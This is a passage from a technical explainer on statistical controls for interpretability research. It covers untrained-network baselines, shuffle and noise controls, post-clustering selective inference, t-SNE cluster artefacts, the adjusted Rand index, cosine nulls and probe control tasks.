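Features from the randomised models scored similarly to those from the trained models in many settings, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. Only the noise control scored near chance. A researcher who had used only that control would have found a large effect and credited it to training, although random weights produce most of it.

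The models with redrawn weights were also closer to the trained models than the step-0 models were. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the size of the weights can change a lot during training, and their redrawing preserved it.

A random network may have interpretable features because they are already present in the text. A feature could be as simple as the presence of a particular word. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. A random layer with weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which is the same few features mixed by a different matrix, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

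The trained and random models did differ in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, most features in every layer responded to only one token or a few. In trained models, the spread grew in the later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still fitting their descriptions. Training had therefore produced more abstract features, which the average interpretability score did not reveal. The overlap may also be weaker in small networks, because the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear gap.

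*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clear gap between trained models and untrained controls. The study looked for features in the individual dimensions of three language models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and their random versions scored 0.60 to 0.68. The random scores are above 0.5 because similar embeddings stay similar under random weights. A search without labels found no features in two of the random models and only one in the third. That feature responded to an incoherent set of tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". But each model had only one random copy, and with B = 1 the smallest possible p for any single model is 0.5.

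In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put the randomness in the autoencoder instead of the language model. They used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted what the autoencoder could learn about it. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. The table compares this version with fully trained autoencoders.

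| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If directions that stay close to random do this well, high scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. But a cosine of 0.8 still allows an angle of 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. With directions frozen, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Prediction from a single feature was less affected, and in one setting the frozen version matched the trained one at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

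They also ran a positive control, which tests whether the method finds structure known to be there. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An experimenter can run a similar check by planting three clusters in artificial activations and seeing whether the analysis finds them. If it doesn't, a negative result on the real network is only weak evidence that the network has no clusters.

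Neither study can replace the other, because they randomised different components. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and let the autoencoder learn freely, which tests whether the scores depend on what the language model learned. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma, and randomised the autoencoder, so their baselines can't show whether Gemma learned anything.

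### When the control is too easy

The noise control in the Heap experiments was easy to beat because it destroyed nearly everything at once. Shuffling can fail in the same way when the data are smooth.

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied whether the hidden units of small networks that learn to solve the equations of physics follow physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. Each network has five layers of 128 units and takes in a position and a time. As a control, the researchers shuffled each quantity's values across positions and times. Every quantity they tried scored more than 5 standard deviations above the shuffled values, so they rejected the test.

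A smooth quantity changes little from one point to the next, as do the activations of almost any network that takes position and time as inputs. Two unrelated smooth curves often rise and fall together over long stretches, so their correlation is high. Shuffling one of the curves removes its smoothness and leaves jagged noise, which rarely correlates with anything. A shuffled control therefore can't rule out smoothness as the explanation for a match.

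The effect is large even with 40 inputs. Suppose the inputs to the example network were 40 neighbouring positions along a line, and that a unit and a concept both changed so slowly that each had only about 5 independent values. Correlations between unrelated pairs would then have a standard deviation of about 1/√4 = 0.5, compared with 0.16 for shuffled pairs. A correlation of 0.5 would be ordinary for an unrelated pair, but compared with the shuffled pairs it would appear to be 3 standard deviations above chance.

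Patil and colleagues used other networks as the control instead. For each of the six equations in the first part of the study, they took 5 untrained networks and 15 that had learned other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of the values from those 20. All 25 quantities had passed the shuffle control. Against the other networks, 16 passed with a probe on the whole layer, and 13 with the best single feature of a sparse autoencoder.

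The quantities that passed tended to have sharp or distinctive shapes. For the Burgers equation, which forms shock waves, a probe recovered the steepness of the solution with an R² of 0.85, against a threshold of 0.43. The gap was wider for the diffusion term, one of the parts of the equation that the network has to balance, with an R² of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.07. The researchers then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations. All five held, including the prediction that the plain size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not beat the control by the required margin.

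A control can also be too hard to beat, as the heat equation shows. Its solution is a smooth bump that slowly flattens, and probes recovered its features almost perfectly from every network, trained or not. The trained network had learned the solution with an error of 0.1%, but the control's probe score was already too high for training to improve it much. When a trained network fails to beat its control, the experimenter should check whether the control is already near the maximum score. If it is, a harder concept or a finer measurement may show a difference.

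Training can also change a network's features without teaching it the task. One network failed almost completely to solve its equation, with an error of 98%, but still beat the control on all four of its quantities with single features.

### Structure that is there without training

If untrained networks show a pattern just as strongly, there is no reason to say that training produced it, though the pattern may still be worth studying. Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that an image network with random weights has units that each respond most to a particular number of dots, whatever the dots look like. They traced this tuning to combinations of simpler units whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number. The lack of training makes the finding more interesting to anyone who wonders how a sense of number could arise in a newborn animal.

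Comparisons with the brain have produced many such results. On one of the two tests in Parra's study where training on English helped, random models reached a correlation of 0.274, compared with 0.266 for models trained on computer code and 0.325 for models trained on English stories. Without the random models, the score for code would have looked like evidence that code teaches a network something about language. On two further tests, training on English gave no clear advantage over code. Parra recommends reporting the difference between a model's brain score and that of a matched random network, and describes that network as a reference, not a chance level.

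Untrained networks sometimes seem to do better than trained ones. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) showed 720 photographs to small image networks and compared the activations with brain scans of three people who had seen the same photographs. For each pair of photographs, he measured how much the network's responses differed and how much the brain's did, and correlated the two sets of differences. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, untrained networks scored 0.053 and trained ones 0.022. In an area that responds to objects, the trained networks scored higher.

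The V1 result did not hold up, and the paper now opens with a note to that effect. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), Leutenegger traced the result to the way he had prepared the data. He had measured differences by correlating activation vectors without first subtracting each unit's average. All the vectors then share a common profile, and the correlation between two of them depends heavily on how strongly each photograph excites the network overall. The brain data had the same flaw. Once he standardised the network's units, the untrained network's lead of 0.030 became a deficit of 0.011. When he instead fitted a regression from activations to brain responses, the trained network did better in all five seeds. In a second dataset, with eight people and the usual normalisation, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

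Anyone who clusters activations by correlation can make the same mistake. Subtracting each unit's average over the inputs first is an easy precaution. A control with no network is also worth trying. In one such control, a single brightness value per photograph matched V1 with a score of 0.054, about the same as the untrained network's.

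## Testing whether the clusters exist

Untrained networks and the other controls help show where a pattern came from, but they don't test whether the pattern exists. K-means returned three clusters for the example network because the experimenter asked for three. The experimenter still has to find out whether the activations fall into separate groups or form one continuous cloud that the algorithm divided.

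### How the algorithms form groups

K-means needs to know the number of clusters, k, in advance. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe a common version, Lloyd's algorithm, which:

1. picks k of the data points at random as starting centres;
2. assigns every point to its nearest centre;
3. moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

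K-means is meant to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres, and none of its steps checks for a gap between the groups. For example, if seven evenly spaced points lie at 1 to 7 and the two centres start at 1 and 2, point 1 forms one group and the other six points form the second. The centres then move to 1 and 4.5, and point 2 joins the first group. This moves the centres to 1.5 and 5, and point 3 joins the first group too. After that no point changes group, and the algorithm returns {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. Starting the centres at 6 and 7 instead gives {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. The data have no gap, and the position of the boundary depends on the starting centres.

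Hierarchical clustering, the method Elman used for his tree of words, starts with every point in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The distance between two clusters can be the distance between their nearest members (single linkage), the distance between their furthest members (complete linkage) or the average distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster (average linkage). Ward's method instead merges the two clusters that add least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster's mean. The merges form a tree, which the experimenter can cut to get any number of clusters from 1 to 40. A long stretch of the tree without a merge may indicate separate groups, but random points produce some long stretches too.

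### One bell curve, cut in half

Suppose the 40 inputs differ along only one direction, and their positions on it come from a single bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. K-means with two clusters cuts the curve near the middle. The upper half of a bell curve has an average of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and the lower half has an average of −0.80, so the two group means lie 1.6 standard deviations apart. Within each half, the standard deviation is only √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60. An ordinary t-test on two groups of 20 then gives

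t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 8.4

This corresponds to a p-value of roughly one in a billion. The split also accounts for 64% of the variance (0.80²). A paper could report both figures as strong evidence for two clusters, even though the data contain no clusters.

In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment 2,000 times. Each time, they drew 200 points from one bell curve, split them into two groups with Ward's method and compared the groups with a t-test. The p-values were far too small. A valid test would have produced p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

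### Testing groups that came from the same data

The t-test assumes that somebody chose the groups before seeing the data. Clustering uses the data to form groups that are far apart, so a large difference between their means is expected. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2022) shows that splitting the sample does not solve this problem.

In the bell curve example, the experimenter clusters 20 inputs and finds a boundary near 0. To test the clusters on 20 new inputs, the experimenter can only assign each one to a cluster by which side of that boundary it falls on. The new groups then also have means about 1.6 apart. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of tests for hypotheses that came from the data, notes that this point still causes confusion in the scientific literature.

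The solution that Gao and colleagues propose is to take the clustering into account when calculating the p-value. They consider only the datasets that would have led the algorithm to these same two clusters. If the true means were equal, in what share of those datasets would the cluster means be at least as far apart as the observed ones? To make the calculation manageable, they hold everything else fixed and slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres. At some distances the algorithm still returns the same two clusters, and at others it doesn't. With D as the distance between the means,

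p = P(D is at least the observed distance and gives the same clusters) / P(D gives the same clusters)

In the bell curve, suppose the point nearest the boundary is 0.03 away from it. Each half can move inwards by 0.03 before that point changes sides, so k-means returns the same clusters only if their means are at least 1.60 − 0.06 = 1.54 apart. For two groups of 20 chosen in advance, the probability of means at least 1.54 apart would be about 1.1 in a million, and of means at least 1.60 apart about 0.42 in a million. The p-value is the second probability divided by the first, about 0.38. A difference of 1.60 is therefore ordinary among datasets that k-means would split into these same clusters.

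Gao and colleagues tried their test on gene activity in 600 memory T cells, a single type of blood cell, after dividing the cells into three clusters with Ward's method. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of clusters, while theirs gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they used 200 cells from each of three different types, their test gave p-values between 10⁻⁷³ and 10⁻²⁷ for two pairs and an even smaller one for the third.

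Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means. The problem also affects tests on single units, which experimenters often run after finding clusters to see which units differ between them. In the simulations in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023), ordinary tests gave p-values that were far too small even for features whose true means were the same in both clusters.

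### How badly activations fit the assumptions

The basic version of the test assumes that each measurement is a true mean plus normally distributed noise, and that this noise is independent across features and has the same known size in each. Gao and colleagues concede that researchers are unlikely to know the size of the noise in practice.

Activations fit this noise model badly. A network with frozen weights gives the same activations every time for the same input, so there is no measurement noise. The "noise" has to stand for the variation between inputs of the same kind, and the experimenter doesn't know how large that variation is. Some units vary much more than others, and many rise and fall together. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero whenever the sum it computes is negative, so it can have the same value for half the inputs, which can't happen with a bell curve.

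Estimating the noise within the clusters underestimates it. In the bell curve, the standard deviation within each half is 0.60 instead of 1, which lowers the p-value from 0.38 to about 0.07. Estimating the noise from all the points together counts any real gap between clusters as noise. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, measured both errors in simulations. With the within-cluster estimate, the k-means test gave false positives 16.1% of the time at a 5% threshold. With the estimate from all points, it detected only 18% of real differences, compared with 78% when the true noise level was used.

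Several newer tests relax the assumptions. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (Yun and Barber, 2023) doesn't require knowing the size of the noise, but still assumes that it is equal in every feature. The 2026 test by Chen and Gao allows any pattern of spread and correlation. In simulations, it rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses, close to the intended 5%, and found 99% of the real differences. But the two clusters being compared must together contain at least two more points than there are features, so 64 units require 66 inputs, and the experimenter has 40. Reducing the activations to five dimensions would lower the requirement to seven points, but the experimenter should choose those dimensions using other inputs, because the test's guarantee doesn't cover dimensions fitted to the points being tested.

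A test also exists for clusters in a neural network's internal activations. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the test's false positive rate stayed near the intended level in simulations with estimated noise but sometimes exceeded it when the noise wasn't normal. The zeros that ReLU produces remain a problem. The closest parallel is *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026), which develops a test for counts with many extra zeros because existing cluster tests don't cover such data.

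None of these tests can be trusted unmodified on 40 inputs and 64 ReLU units, but they still help explain why the ordinary p-value fails.

### Tests that can answer "one"

A more direct approach is to test whether the data contain more than one cluster. The answer depends partly on what counts as a cluster, and Hivert and colleagues point out that there is no commonly accepted formal definition. Tests therefore differ in how they define data without clusters.

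| Method | Data without clusters are | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap statistic | Spread evenly through a box | Clouds of other shapes; unequal clusters |
| Dip test | Any distribution with a single peak | Clusters too close together to form two peaks |
| SigClust | One normal cloud, stretched in any way | Any single cloud that isn't normal |
| Density-based clustering | One dense region, or none | The settings for distance and cluster size |

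The gap statistic compares how quickly the within-cluster sum of squares falls as k rises in the real data and in random points from a box of the same size. For each k,

Gap(k) = average of log W(k) in the random data − log W(k) in the real data

where W(k) is the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres. The usual rule picks the smallest k whose gap is no more than one standard error below the gap for k + 1. With the bell curve, going from one cluster to two reduces W by 64%. But with evenly spread points it falls by 75%, so the gap shrinks by about 0.37 and the rule correctly picks one cluster.

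The dip test measures how far the cumulative distribution of one-dimensional data is from the closest distribution with a single peak. An equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the test can't detect clusters closer than that, no matter how many inputs there are.

A dip test on fresh inputs can avoid the problem with sample splitting because it doesn't require assigning those inputs to clusters. After clustering the original 40 inputs, the experimenter fixes the line through two of the centres, projects the new inputs onto it and tests whether their positions have two peaks. If the new inputs come from one normal cloud, their positions form a single bell curve along any line chosen in advance, so the test remains valid.

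SigClust splits the data in two with k-means and divides the within-cluster sum of squares by the total. It then repeats this on data simulated from a single normal cloud and tests whether the real ratio is unusually small. For a single bell curve, the ratio is about 0.36 in both the real and the simulated data, so the 64% of variance explained by the split is not evidence of two clusters. SigClust is designed for data with more features than samples, but it still has to estimate the cloud's shape from those samples.

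Density-based methods identify clusters as crowded regions separated by emptier space. HDBSCAN, the best known, can leave points unassigned and can find one cluster or none. Its common Python version won't return a single cluster unless the user enables that option, which is important when testing whether the data contain separate clusters at all. With 40 points in 64 dimensions, every region is nearly empty, so the choice of settings can easily determine the result.

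### Rerunning the whole analysis on one cloud

For a small network, the most practical test is to repeat the entire analysis on artificial data that have no clusters but resemble the real activations in other ways. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, describes a program called ClusterDE that does this: it makes synthetic data with one cluster, then repeats both the clustering and the search for features that distinguish the clusters. For the example network, the experimenter would:

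1. put every step from the raw activations to the final score into one piece of code, including any rescaling and the choice of k;
2. generate 99 sets of 40 points from a single cloud, using the noise with matched mean and covariance described among the controls;
3. run the code on each set;
4. count how many sets score at least as high as the real activations and calculate p as with the untrained networks.

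Suppose the 99 sets score 0.41 on average and 0.55 at most, and the trained network scores 0.62 (invented numbers). The network's score is higher than all 99, so p = 1/100, and one stretched normal cloud is an unlikely explanation. Testing whether training produced the clusters still requires a comparison with the untrained networks.

The test is rather conservative because real clusters stretch the covariance, which makes the matched cloud just as long. It can still detect distinct clusters. Dividing two tight, well-separated groups on a line into two clusters explains nearly 100% of the variance, while dividing a matched bell curve the same way explains only 64%.

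Beating the matched cloud doesn't prove that there are clusters, however, because the cloud is normal and a single group of activations may not be. Several shapes without separate groups can beat it:

- Flat spreads. If the points lie evenly along a line, a cut at the middle explains 75% of the variance, compared with 64% for the bell curve.
- ReLU zeros. A ReLU unit whose total follows one bell curve centred on zero has a heap of zeros and a tail. The best split of its activations explains about 74%. The heap is real, but the activation function put it there.
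- Curved sheets. Points spread evenly around a ring have no gaps, yet three clusters explain 68% of their variance. A matched normal cloud fills in the hole and gives only 54%.
- Skew. A moderately long tail hardly affects the variance explained, which is 65% for an exponential distribution. But it can affect the silhouette, another common score. For each point, the silhouette compares the average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster, as (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. K-means tends to put a few extreme inputs in a cluster of their own, and all the others then get high silhouettes because the extremes are so far away.

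With enough inputs, even a slight departure from a normal cloud becomes statistically significant. For ReLU units, the experimenter can build a better null by drawing a normal cloud with the same mean and covariance as the units' totals before the ReLU, then setting the negative values to zero. Untrained networks already share the ReLU and much of any curvature that comes from the inputs. For a ring or a sheet, it helps to look for empty space directly, for example with the dip test on fresh inputs.

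### Confident counts from systems without clusters

Brain researchers have had a similar problem with recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. They cluster the momentary voltage patterns and interpret the cluster centres as a small set of brain states, called microstates. Two findings seem to support this interpretation. The centres are very similar across recordings, and the meta-criterion, which combines several measures of cluster quality, gives a best number of clusters.

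von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, tested both arguments on four simulated systems whose states move continuously and form one connected shape. One was the Lorenz system, whose path looks like a butterfly, and another was a model of brain activity that travels around a closed ring. They simulated each system 50 times from random starting points. The meta-criterion recommended between 4 and 8 clusters, and k-means put its centres in much the same places every time.

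Part of the first result comes from the method. The meta-criterion gives a score of zero to any number of clusters below four, so it could not have returned one, two or three, whatever the data. This rule doesn't explain why the answers went up to 8, and von Wegner and Hermann leave open whether the criterion has some other bias. An experimenter who reads "the best number of clusters is 4" should check whether the method could have given a lower number.

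The bell curve helps explain why the centres are reproducible. Every large sample from it gives two centres near −0.80 and 0.80, because those positions fit the shape best. If each of the example network's 5 seeds produced a single cloud with the same lopsided shape, k-means would divide all five clouds in much the same way. Agreement between seeds can therefore show that the shape is reproducible without showing that it has gaps.

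The researchers also applied HDBSCAN, which found a single cluster in all four systems and in real recordings from 50 people. This supports the view that microstates are sections of one continuous structure, but the researchers had set a minimum distance to stop HDBSCAN from breaking thin curves into tiny pieces, which biases it toward finding fewer clusters. As a positive control, they ran it on artificial data with 4 to 8 separate clusters, and it found the right number. HDBSCAN can therefore detect distinct clusters, but it may still miss ones that lie close together.

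### A test that almost any data would pass

A recent study of language models shows how easily a check on clusters can become circular. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, took the token embeddings from 11 models and divided each set into 40 clusters with k-means. The test of whether the clusters were real was a measure of cohesion:

β = similarity to the token's own cluster centre − average similarity to the other 39 centres

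The mean β over clusters was between 0.111 and 0.276 and significantly above zero in every model. Korun took a positive β as evidence that the clusters were not artefacts of k-means.

But k-means assigns each token to its nearest centre, so we should expect a positive β even from data without clusters. It isn't quite guaranteed, because k-means used ordinary distance while β uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between vectors. In the bell curve cut at zero, which has no clusters, every point has a cosine of 1 with its own centre and −1 with the other, so β is 2, the highest value possible. That is more than seven times the largest value in the study, although the example is extreme because a line has only two directions.

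The significance test doesn't help, because it compares β with zero, and zero isn't what k-means gives on structureless data. The study included no such data for comparison. A second version of β compares tokens within a cluster with one another instead of with the centre, which makes it less circular. It was weaker and often not significant. Korun interprets this to mean that the clusters are diffuse, with opposites such as "hot" and "cold" in the same one. It would also be explained by k-means cutting a single cloud of tokens into 40 pieces.

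The embeddings may well have real clusters. To test this, one could calculate β for 40 clusters in noise with the same mean and covariance, and see whether β is higher for the embeddings.

### Gaps that come from the plot

The experimenter first noticed the three clusters in a two-dimensional plot. Two popular methods for making such plots, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points together but don't preserve distances, so the gaps between groups can be much larger in the plot than in the activations.

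In t-SNE, each point i gives every other point j an affinity, a number that is high for near neighbours:

affinity of i for j = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance between two points, and the sum runs over all points other than i. The method adjusts σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the points on the page until their affinities there, calculated with a different formula, match the original affinities as closely as possible.

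Adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the affinities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). Suppose points are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups. The squared distances are 1 and 9, and the silhouette is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette drops to 0.04, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same plot.

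Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero. They also demonstrated this with gene data from 2,638 cells by building an "impostor" dataset whose points were almost equally far from one another. Its t-SNE plot showed the same obvious clusters as the original data's plot and was practically indistinguishable from it.

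The impostor does keep the order of the distances, so each cell still has the same nearest neighbours. Its clusters are very faint, and the plot exaggerates them. In another demonstration, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all exactly the same distance apart, and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced very different plots. The researchers designed the changes to have this effect, so random noise won't necessarily give such dramatic results. But nearly equal distances are common in high-dimensional data. For example, distances between points of independent normal noise in 64 dimensions typically differ from their average by only about 9%.

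t-SNE plots can also hide clusters. When the researchers added a single point at the centre of 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, the clusters disappeared from the plot. The extra point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others. A plot of the principal components still showed the two groups.

UMAP has similar weaknesses, according to preliminary experiments in the same paper. It also showed clear clusters for the impostor cells, and its plots of the 200 nearly equidistant points varied greatly, although adding a single point affected it less.

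t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance, so ignoring that amount can reveal groups the noise has obscured. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this, and earlier work had proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data have sufficiently distinct ones. The plots are therefore a reasonable place to look for candidate clusters, but the size of a gap in them means very little.

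A principal component plot is a useful second view because projecting points onto fewer dimensions never increases the distance between them. If two groups are far apart in the plot, they are at least that far apart in the activations. The experimenter can also make t-SNE plots of the matched noise and of a few untrained networks, using the same settings. If some of these also show three islands, the islands in the original plot are not evidence of clusters. K-means should run on the 64 activations, or on a reduced version chosen beforehand, because running it on the two t-SNE coordinates would measure gaps that t-SNE had added.

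## Testing whether a cluster or direction matches a concept

Suppose the three clusters in the example network are real. The 40 inputs are photographs of animals, vehicles and buildings, and the clusters seem to match these categories. Before concluding that the clusters reflect the kind of object, the experimenter needs to know how closely the clusters and categories agree, and how closely they would agree by chance.

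### Comparing clusters with labels

This table counts the photographs of each kind in each cluster (all the numbers are invented).

| | Animals | Vehicles | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Cluster 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Cluster 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The Rand index is the fraction of input pairs on which two groupings agree, meaning that the two inputs are together in both groupings or apart in both. Forty inputs make 780 pairs. Here 123 are together in both groupings and 409 are apart in both, so the index is 532/780, or 0.68.

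Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs, so this value is less impressive than it sounds. The clusters and the labels each put 247 of the 780 pairs together. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 247 × 247 / 780 ≈ 78 pairs to be together in both and 364 to be apart in both, giving an index of 0.57. With more groups, the chance level is even higher. Two unrelated divisions of the inputs into ten groups of four agree on 86% of pairs, because most pairs are apart in both.

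The adjusted Rand index removes this chance agreement:

ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

For the table, this is (0.682 − 0.567) / (1 − 0.567) ≈ 0.27. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated groupings score 0 on average, regardless of the number of groups.

For a permutation test, the experimenter shuffles the labels among the photographs and recomputes the index, say 999 times. With groups of these sizes, only about 5% of shuffles give an index above 0.07. If none reaches 0.27, p = 1/1,000. An index of 0.10 would also be significant, though the clusters would match the labels only loosely. An experimenter who tries all 10 concepts needs a permutation test of the maximum index, as with the 640 correlations.

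A low index doesn't always mean a poor match. If the labels put all animals together but the network separates birds from mammals, the index could be well below 1 even if the objects in each cluster all have the same label.

### Small cosines are normal

A concept can also correspond to a direction, such as the line from the average activations for dark photographs to the average for bright ones. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A cosine near 0 doesn't by itself show that the network has learned to keep two concepts separate.

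But random directions are nearly perpendicular too. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. With 64 units, the standard deviation is 0.125, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.25 and 0.25. In a language model with 2,048 dimensions, it is 0.022.

For the same reason, a small cosine can be strong evidence of a match. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed a vector for each of 48 emotions by averaging a language model's activations on texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts. He compared it with the direction that most raises the probability of the emotion's name. In the larger of two models, the average cosine was only 0.09, but unrelated directions there have a standard deviation of about 0.014. Given the names of 12 emotions, the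 closest one was correct 78% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. For mathematical concepts it was correct 28% of the time. (Both figures are for names that are a single token.)

The 1/√d rule assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is rarely true of activations. If nearly all the variation in the 64 units lies in 5 dimensions, random directions within those dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a cosine of 0.5 is unremarkable. For a safer null distribution, one can shuffle the concept labels, recompute the directions from the shuffled labels, and take their cosines.

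How the experimenter found the directions also matters. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction in which a feature moves the activations from the direction a probe uses to read it. Suppose brightness moves two units by (1, 0) and being outdoors moves them by (0.8, 0.6). The brightness probe has to be perpendicular to the outdoors direction, so it uses (1, −1.33), and the outdoors probe uses (0, 1.67). Each probe reads its feature exactly, but the two features have a cosine of 0.8 while their probes have a cosine of −0.8. Garg and colleagues point out that each probe has to be roughly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the features don't have to be perpendicular to one another.

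### Why a probe fits any labels on 40 inputs

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept looks for a flat boundary with the "yes" inputs on one side. It has 65 adjustable numbers, one weight for each unit and one constant. To fit 40 labels exactly, it needs to satisfy 40 equations, one for each input:

w · x + b = +1 for "yes", or −1 for "no"

Here x is the input's activation vector, w the weights and b the constant. If the points are in general position, with no exact coincidences such as three points on one line, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels.

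Cover's counting argument covers larger numbers of inputs as well. When one more point joins the data, every labelling that a boundary could already produce can be extended to it in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways if a boundary with that labelling can pass exactly through the new point, and counting those cases is the same problem with one dimension fewer. Adding these up for N points in d dimensions gives the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce:

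2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 40 and d = 64, the total is 2⁴⁰, which is every possible labelling. A probe's accuracy on the inputs it trained on therefore says nothing about the concept. With 130 inputs, a boundary can still produce exactly half of all labellings. With 200, it can produce fewer than one in a million.

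The experimenter can instead train the probe on the original inputs and test it on 40 fresh ones, half "yes" and half "no". A probe that guesses gets 26 or more right (65%) about 4% of the time, so 65% is just significant at the 5% level for a concept chosen beforehand. With 10 concepts and a Bonferroni correction, the probe needs 29 right (72.5%). These figures don't apply if the fresh inputs are unbalanced, because a probe that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time when 80% of the answers are "no".

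### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate even on fresh data because it has memorised its training examples. The same words recur in language data, so a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article. It would then do well on new sentences even if the activations identified only the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much their probes could memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

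| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise far more. On a task about which word in a sentence depends on which, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

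Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

A control task of this kind needs items that recur. If all the photographs are different, learning random labels for the training photographs can't help a probe predict the labels of new ones, so control accuracy will be about 50% for any probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has a control with this limitation for networks that process sequences. It shuffled the labels between whole sequences, ten times across three model seeds. The control probes' accuracy was within about a quarter of a percentage point of what guessing from the position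 in the sequence would give, while nearly all the real probes came close to 100%. This control is useful for catching mistakes in the code, but it is a poor test of memorising. If the example network's inputs were 10 photographs in four versions each, the experimenter could give each photograph a random label, train the probe on some versions and test it on the others.

### Objections to selectivity

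*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That claim is too strong, because a probe on an untrained network may also be selective.

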